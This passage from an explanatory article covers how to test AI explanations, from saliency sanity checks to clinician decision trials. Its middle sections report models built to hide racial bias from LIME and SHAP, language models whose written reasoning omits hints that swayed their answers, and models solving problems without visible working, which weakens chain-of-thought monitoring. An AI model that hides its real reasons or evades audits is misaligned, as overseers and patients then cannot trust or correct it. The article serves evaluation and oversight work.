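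The assessor can reduce the problem by taking replacement values from similar real patients. Another approach, which Krishna and colleagues describe, is to retrain the model without the important inputs and measure how much worse it performs. This avoids giving the model strange inputs, but it tests a different model. Without the hospital stay, the retrained model might learn to rely on the ward's medication records, and the assessor could wrongly conclude that the stay had not mattered to the original model. Retraining also requires access that a hospital rarely has.

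Deleting a reason to see whether the advice changes gives the wrong answer when a patient has more than one sufficient reason. The patient with all three facts has two, so removing either one leaves the advice unchanged, and both would fail the test. To test a sufficient reason, the assessor should instead hold its inputs fixed and vary all the others. To test a counterfactual explanation, the assessor should make exactly the stated change, such as giving Berlin a dry runway, and run the software again.

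### Randomize the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model no longer works. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways on heat maps for image classifiers. First, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back toward the input, and compared the heat maps before and after. Second, they trained a new network on data with shuffled labels. It could memorize those labels but did no better than guessing on new images.

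Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the network the researchers randomized. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. The maps from the methods that failed looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if an explanation of CT scans stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, it never explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

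Comparing the maps by eye isn't a reliable way to run the check. With two further methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network, but the maps no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for the answer (positive) and which counted against it (negative). The correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost at once when it included these signs, but stayed high when it ignored them.

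The same idea applies to text explanations. If the streaming service replaced its recommender with a random number generator and the Danish film came up, a caption writer that works from viewing history would still produce "because you enjoy Scandinavian crime drama".

A method may fail a sanity check because of the test pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label. Pictures with a single object probably cause failures because almost any map will highlight that object, whether or not the network has learned anything.

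People also read too much into passing a randomization test, which shows only that an explanation depends on the network's weights. A tool that listed the inputs in exactly the wrong order of importance would depend on the weights just as much. Yet *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its heat maps changed a lot after randomization and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

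### Compare two methods on the same case

Most practitioners already do this. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that they disagreed. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the scores themselves, since different methods measure different things. They compared the most important inputs, the order of those inputs, and whether each counted for or against the output. The researchers turned these into six measures, of which the simplest is

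feature agreement = inputs that appear in both top-k lists / k

They then compared six methods on four datasets. On a network that classified news stories, the methods mostly put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods had almost no correlation pixel by pixel (0.001).

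Chance overlap inflates some of the higher scores. For the criminal risk data, the researchers compared the top five of only seven inputs. Any two lists of five must then share at least three inputs, and two random lists would share 71% of their inputs on average. An assessor should work out the chance level before accepting a score as evidence of agreement.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the antibiotic example, LIME and Shapley values gave earlier exposure opposite signs because they measure different things. But practitioners often have no principled way to settle such a conflict. In 86% of responses to Krishna and colleagues' online study, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or didn't know what to do.

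Agreement between explanations can be just as misleading. Related methods can share a flaw, and some pairs of gradient methods agreed consistently in the experiments. Developers can also train a model so that its explanations agree, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a training method that lets them adjust the amount of disagreement. Agreement between that model's explanations comes partly from the training, so it is weak evidence that either explanation is true.

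### Explanations of cancer slides

Developers in cancer pathology commonly use heat maps to check that a model uses tumor tissue to make its predictions. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) notes that hardly anyone has investigated whether these maps are valid.

*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (2026) compared four methods on three networks that detect cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue. One measure was the overlap between the area a method highlighted and the area pathologists had marked, divided by the total area covered by either. GradCAM++ did best on this measure, with 0.52, according to Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026). Two areas of equal size get that score when they share about two-thirds of their surface. SHAP did best on the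 deletion measure, with 0.61.

On a single benchmark, the researchers found that no method was best on every measure. Yesil Science's summary that the tools "cannot agree on what matters most" goes further than the study, because this result doesn't show how often two methods highlight different tissue on the same slide.

A map's overlap with pathologists' markings measures its plausibility. If a map misses the tumor, either the map is wrong or it correctly shows that the network relied on another part of the image. Yesil Science suggests GradCAM++ for daily work and SHAP for audits. This would give pathologists the more familiar map and reserve the more faithful one for people who see the case later, although only the pathologist has a chance to stop a wrong diagnosis.

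### Models built to look harmless

The checks so far rely on the supplier being honest. Slack and colleagues showed that someone can build a biased model whose attributions look harmless. Some of their models decided entirely by race, yet LIME and SHAP identified irrelevant factors as the important ones. The deception worked because the models discriminated on real people's records but not on the artificial records that LIME and SHAP create to produce their explanations.

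Comparing LIME with SHAP wouldn't expose such a model, because the same method can fool both. A deletion test has the same weakness if it uses artificial records. The assessor should instead examine the model's outputs for real cases, for example by comparing defendants of different races whose records are otherwise alike. A buyer who has reason to distrust the supplier should also ask for access to the model itself.

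### When a language model writes its own reasons

Suppose the hospital replaces its risk model with a language model that reads the patient's notes, recommends a drug and writes a paragraph of reasons. Many language models also write out their steps before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. The system that made the recommendation writes both texts, but they may not accurately record how it reached that recommendation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that when an ordinary language model writes out its thinking on request, that text is under the same pressure to look helpful as its other outputs. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, describes an Anthropic study that traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model sometimes produced a plausible chain of reasoning to fit an answer it had been given.

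Few assessors can trace a model's internals, so researchers mostly use a narrower test, which *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes. They add a cue that sways the answer and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In the hospital, the model might recommend vancomycin for a patient before the tester adds "the consultant is leaning toward ceftriaxone" to the notes. If the model switches to ceftriaxone but cites only the patient's past cultures, its explanation omits what changed the recommendation.

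In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2025, Anthropic researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily honest.

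Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, again including DeepSeek-R1, and found that they mentioned the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. The models mentioned hints that appealed to somebody's opinion, like the remark about the consultant, only 53.9% of the time.

The test covers only answers that a planted hint had changed, so a rate of 25% doesn't mean that three-quarters of the model's explanations are false. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a requirement based on this test has to define what counts as mentioning the hint.

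The requirement also has to specify which text the tester reads. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only about 28.6% of their final answers. A doctor who sees only the final answer would miss most of these mentions.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A model's written reasoning can't faithfully report steps that the model never writes down. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Its researchers gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. Earlier models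 had been limited to problems that would take such a student an estimated six minutes or so. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, add that some of the properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers found that models that predict text better after their initial training can also do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain architectural changes. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies, but they expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

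*Chain of Thought Monitorability* offers some reassurance, because a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the written text. But choosing between two antibiotics takes only a handful of steps, far fewer than a 40-minute competition problem, and a current model may not need to write any of them down. The paragraph the doctor reads could therefore have been written entirely for the doctor and played no part in producing the recommendation.

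Training may help. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that is informative about their outputs. Monitoring improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. But written reasoning can predict an answer without having produced it, so the hospital would still have to test the trained model.

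### What an assessor can still check

An assessor can verify much of a written explanation without knowing how the model works.

If the model cites a guideline, software can confirm that the document exists and a person can confirm that the passage supports the claim. These checks show that the reason is sound, but they don't show that the model used it. To test whether it did, the assessor can remove the guideline from the model's input and see whether the advice changes, although a model that learned the guideline in training may give the same advice anyway.

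**Calculations.** Suppose a language model in the cockpit writes that Hanover is 40 minutes away and the aircraft burns 2,400 kg of fuel an hour, so the 3,200 kg on board will leave 1,600 kg on landing. Anyone can redo the sum and compare the figures with the instruments. Developers can also have the model turn the problem into a short program that ordinary software runs, so that the program is a true account of how the system got its answer. Young notes that this doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning, and someone still has to check that the program fits the problem.

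**Changing a stated reason.** If the model recommends a broader antibiotic "because of the recent hospital stay", the assessor can delete the stay from the notes and ask again. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so one changed answer proves little. If the model recommends the broader drug in 18 of 20 runs with the stay in the notes and in 6 of 20 without it, the stay clearly affects the recommendation. If the second figure were 17, the stay would probably have little effect, unless the patient had another reason that was enough on its own to produce the recommendation, a problem that also affects deletion tests.

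The assessor can also alter the written reasoning instead of the notes. Researchers have shortened chains of thought, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes, then had the model continue to an answer. If the answer doesn't change after a serious mistake is inserted in a step, that step may not have contributed to it, but the model may also have noticed the mistake and corrected it. The size of the effect varies widely between tasks. Šekrst describes a more elaborate method that removes the information in one step from the model's weights. Only some of the steps tested this way affected the answer.

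If the advice stays the same no matter which stated reason the assessor removes, the hospital shouldn't present the paragraph as an explanation. It may still contain good medical reasons for the drug, which a doctor can judge as they would a colleague's argument.

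## Testing whether the explanation improves decisions

An explanation can accurately describe how the system works and still distract the person deciding, as the red mark on Berlin's runway distracted some of the pilots. To find out whether an explanation helps, a developer has to give it to the people who would receive it in practice and count how often they decide correctly.

### Designing the test

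The test needs three groups. One group decides without AI, another sees only the recommendation, and the last sees the recommendation with its explanation. The difference between the last two groups' decisions is the effect of the explanation. If the developer leaves out the recommendation-only group, the effect of the recommendation will be wrongly attributed to the explanation.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. Adding the heat map raised accuracy by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The review mistakenly lists the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the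 positive effects of explanations on decisions, though 5.2 points of it came from the prediction alone.

Participants should work under the time pressure they would face on the job. A doctor who has one minute to respond to a prompt may get nothing from an explanation that would help if they had ten quiet minutes. Developers should also report results for novices and experts separately.

Some of the recommendations in the test have to be wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so it couldn't show whether people reject bad advice, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The wrong recommendations should resemble the system's real mistakes, including those the recipient could catch by using information the system lacks. For the antibiotic prompt, some test cases should mention last year's infection at another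 hospital in a note that the doctor can find. If the doctor and the software have the same facts, the test can't show whether the explanation helps the doctor use facts the software lacks.

A fourth group can show whether people are using the explanation's content or just finding it persuasive. This group could see shuffled reasons like those in the insulin experiment, where He and colleagues had experts remove any that happened to describe a plausible but rare patient. If doctors did as well with shuffled reasons as with true ones, the content of the true ones would not be improving their decisions.

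### Two rates and a worked example

Total accuracy hides two different effects, so the developer should measure them separately:

- **Correct switching:** of the cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
- **Resistance:** of the cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

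Low correct switching is under-reliance, and low resistance is over-reliance.

Suppose doctors decide 100 cases with two possible answers, and the AI is right in 80. Without help, the doctors are wrong in 30 of those 80 cases, and right in 12 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong. They therefore start with 50 + 12 = 62 right answers. The numbers are invented:

| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with explanation |
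|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the AI is right (80 cases) | 50 | 71 | 77 |
| Right answers where the AI is wrong (20 cases) | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Total right answers | 62 | 77 | 80 |
| Correct switching | | 21 of 30 (70%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Resistance | | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |

The explanation raises accuracy from 77 to 80, although it halves the doctors' resistance to errors. If s is correct switching and r is resistance, the calculation is

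right answers = 62 + 30s − 12(1 − r)

This assumes that people never change their answer in any other case, so a doctor who already agrees with the AI always keeps the same answer. A real test should count the exceptions, because a strange explanation could make a doctor abandon a correct answer that the AI also gave.

### Why a high-assurance setting needs both rates

With the explanation, the doctors get 80 answers right, as many as the AI would have got alone. If the hospital's assurance case includes the claim that doctors reject bad recommendations, that score doesn't support it. The resistance rate measures this directly, and it shows that the doctors now miss three-quarters of the errors they could have caught.

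The two kinds of mistake may also do different amounts of harm. Suppose all 100 recommendations are for ceftriaxone. With the explanation, six more patients avoid an unnecessary broad antibiotic, but three more are left with an undertreated resistant infection. If undertreatment does more than twice as much harm as an unnecessary broad antibiotic, the explanation makes patients worse off overall.

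The AI's accuracy can also change. Suppose the hospital starts using the software in a new clinic, where it is right in only 50 of 100 cases. If both rates and the doctors' own accuracy in each type of case stay the same, the doctors would get about 61 cases right without AI, 59 with the recommendation alone and 56 with the explanation added. In this example, the explanation improves on the bare recommendation only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. A hospital that knew only the totals of 77 and 80 couldn't work this out.

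A recent trial shows how totals can mislead. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced participants looked for bleeding on 50 head scans. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases, and under-reliance reduced accuracy more than over-reliance did. But because the AI was right so often, participants had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. In the invented example, doctors who see only the recommendation wrongly reject it nine times and wrongly accept it six times, even though they wrongly accept it at a higher rate (50% against 30%). The trial's finding is a good reason to work on under-reliance, but not to worry less about over-reliance when a single accepted error could be fatal.

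A requirement for the antibiotic prompt could therefore set a minimum for each rate. Adding the explanation to the recommendation should at least not lower the resistance rate.

### How many wrong recommendations to include

Resistance is harder to measure than accuracy because only some cases test it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 25%, each group needs about 58 cases in which the doctor starts out right and the AI is wrong. In the example, 100 decisions include 12 such cases, so each group has to make about 480 decisions, which could be 20 each from 24 doctors. If the AI were wrong in only 5% of cases, each group would need more than 1,900 decisions. These figures are too low in practice because they are calculated as if each doctor's decisions were independent, and a doctor who accepts one bad recommendation will probably accept others.

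The developer can save effort by including more wrong recommendations in the test than the system makes in practice, then using the two rates to calculate accuracy at the real error rate. However, doctors who see frequent mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be on the ward, and the test would then overstate their resistance to wrong recommendations.

Measuring the rates also requires doctors to answer before they see the recommendation, and giving that first answer may change their final one. If the real software won't ask doctors to decide first, the main test shouldn't either. The no-AI group can then provide an estimate, as in *From Text to Trust* (2025), which calculated how often people who never saw the AI's recommendations would have agreed with the wrong ones. In the example, the doctors already agree with 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations before seeing them. This rises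 to 14 when they see the recommendation and 17 when they also see the explanation, so the AI is responsible for six mistakes without the explanation and nine with it. In one condition of the 2025 study, people who saw the wrong recommendations agreed with them less often than people who hadn't, so good support can make people better at catching errors.

### What experiments with clinicians have found

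In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

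| Format | How often GPT-4's first choice was right | Change in radiologists' accuracy from no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.

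The step-by-step group was 7.2 points more accurate than the single-diagnosis group, but radiologists in the two groups followed wrong diagnoses about equally often. There is therefore no sign that the step-by-step argument itself made them more resistant to the model's errors. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct these errors, but the results support this only in comparison with the ranked list.

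Part of the improvement came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. When the researchers kept only cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage, though a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favored it. The step-by-step reasoning may well have helped radiologists accept good advice, but a cleaner test would attach different explanations to the same diagnosis. It would also need a time limit, which this trial didn't have, and more wrong diagnoses, since each radiologist in the step-by-step group saw only four.

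The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital that chose a format by user satisfaction would have had no reason to avoid the ranked list.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested what happens when a model makes systematic errors. They showed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician was to assess two cases without AI and six with AI predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

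| Model | Change from the 73.0% baseline without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered only about 2.3 points of accuracy (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But even a 7-point recovery would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

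According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted the irrelevant information the model was using, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This weakens the argument that a doctor who sees a bad reason will probably notice that it is bad. A highlighted area on an X-ray may be harder to interpret than the words "asthma: lowers risk", because the doctor has to work out that the model is using bone density and that bone density is a proxy for age. A developer could test this by showing the same bad reason to one group of doctors as a picture and to another in words.

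The wider literature looks more favorable, except when the AI is wrong. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 23 of the 34 studies that directly measured decisions reported a positive effect. Only six directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of those found a benefit and two had negative results, including the Pavia study of COVID-19 predictions. The evidence is also weak overall. The reviewers rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because most had ten or fewer clinicians.

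Only one study in the review tested explanations during live care. Forty-five emergency physicians received predictions and heat maps from an accurate model while treating patients, and they didn't change their diagnoses. A developer whose explanation does well in written cases should still test it on the ward, because clinicians may use it differently there or not at all.

### Why the results conflict

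Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison and the share of wrong advice, but people's own ability also matters. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding an explanation made no significant difference.

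People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task. In one experiment, people classified 81% of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Spitzer and colleagues' study of radiologists resembled the hotel-review case, as GPT-4 alone outperformed every group. An explanation that works for specialists reading easy scans might therefore fail on difficult scans that the AI reads better than they do.

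The finding about explanations doesn't show that they have no effect, because it comes from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways. It is also based on overall performance, which could stay the same if explanations made users more likely to switch to correct recommendations but less likely to resist incorrect ones.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same studies and found that results also differed by whether participants got feedback. Most studies gave participants about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. When people got explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (an effect of −0.31 standard deviations). When they got both, the estimated effect was +0.30,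 though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

This makes sense, because people can't learn which explanations accompany mistakes if nobody tells them when the AI was wrong. But the second estimate comes from only 24 results, and none of the studies gave feedback to some participants but not others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways too.

Feedback can also fail. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

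In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave it to 89% of the supposedly sensitive patients and only 56% of the others, and judged it more effective for the first group. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. On a scale from 0 to 100, the physicians rated its effectiveness at 68 for one group and 47 for the other.

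The physicians followed the labels and so produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of the "sensitive" patients got the drug. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare recovery among treated patients with one label to recovery among treated patients with the other.

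Neither experiment included explanations, so they can't show whether a reason for each label would have helped. The physicians also had no other knowledge of the disease and didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI, so deferring to it was fairly reasonable. Still, the results show why a hospital shouldn't count on doctors to notice an AI's errors by using it. A doctor who prescribes ceftriaxone often can't tell whether the patient would have recovered on something else. Practice on past cases with known culture results would give much clearer feedback, and the hospital could include cases the software got wrong.

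### Telling people how reliable the advice is

If the aim is to help people decide when to follow the AI, telling them how reliable it is may do this more directly than giving reasons for its recommendations. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 members of the public predicted whether Californians earned more than $80,000. The AI was right in 80% of the 40 cases, and participants learned the correct answer after each one.

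| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's record on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Their average scores were also above the AI's 80%, which is rare in this research. Unlike a single figure for overall accuracy, the other two figures change from case to case, so they can help people decide which predictions to doubt.

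Case-specific figures can also mislead users. The researchers chose the eight wrong predictions so that half came with a suitably low figure and half with a high one. Participants who saw either case-specific figure resisted the wrong predictions with low figures more often than participants who saw only the prediction, but resisted those with high figures less often. A developer who displays such a figure should therefore check how often it is high when the system is wrong.

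*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) applies this experiment to medicine and recommends showing doctors the AI's record on similar cases, which it describes as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. But confidence scores did at least as well overall, and the original paper found no significant difference in how often people followed confident errors with either method. The participants also weren't physicians, so a hospital should test the recommendation before adopting it.

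Descriptions of an AI's weak spots have helped people in other tasks. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports studies in which 225 participants judged hotel reviews, satellite images or birds. Telling people how the AI performed on particular groups of cases could increase their accuracy. For the antibiotic prompt, a description might state how often the software underestimates the risk for patients transferred from another hospital.

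A general warning takes less effort to provide. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* compared students told that an AI was wrong 20% of the time, students told that it was right 80% of the time, and students told nothing. Warning people made them less likely to take on the AI's bias. But a warning wasn't enough for most of the Hamburg pilots who had only recommendations, so a developer should test the exact warning in the task it is meant for.

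### Asking for the user's judgement first

Another option is to delay the advice. The doctor enters a diagnosis, or the pilot chooses an airport, before the software shows its recommendation and the reasons for it. The person then has an independent answer to compare with the recommendation.

HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes research published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Clinicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, and people relied on the AI more if they saw an explanation before forming their own view. The findings suggest that asking users to commit to a hypothesis first might reduce over-reliance.

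Some evidence counts against having people decide before they see the AI's advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic software's suggestions improved accuracy significantly if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. People who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice as well as bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) analyzed an experiment that compared deciding before seeing the AI's advice with deciding after. It found that deciding first can improve how people rely on AI, but doesn't necessarily help them tell when the AI is likely to be better than they are and when it isn't.

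Suppose asking first reduces correct switching in the earlier example from 21 to 18 of 30 and raises resistance from 6 to 9 of 12. The doctors still get 50 + 18 + 9 = 77 cases right, the same as with the recommendation alone, but they now abandon three right answers because of the AI instead of six. A film service would have no reason to bother its subscribers with the extra step, but a hospital might gladly accept it if the three patients spared this error would otherwise have received the wrong drug.

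The antibiotic prompt already lets the doctor choose first, because it appears only after the doctor has ordered something else. For the diversion software, an airline could have the pilot tap a preferred airport before the ranking opens. This takes a few seconds, which a pilot has over Hamburg but not during a TCAS collision advisory.

Asking for the person's own choice first can't help when the person and the AI make the same mistake, as they do in 8 of the 100 invented cases. If a pilot has already chosen Hanover, the software's agreement will only reassure them, so the notice about traffic should appear even when the two choices match.
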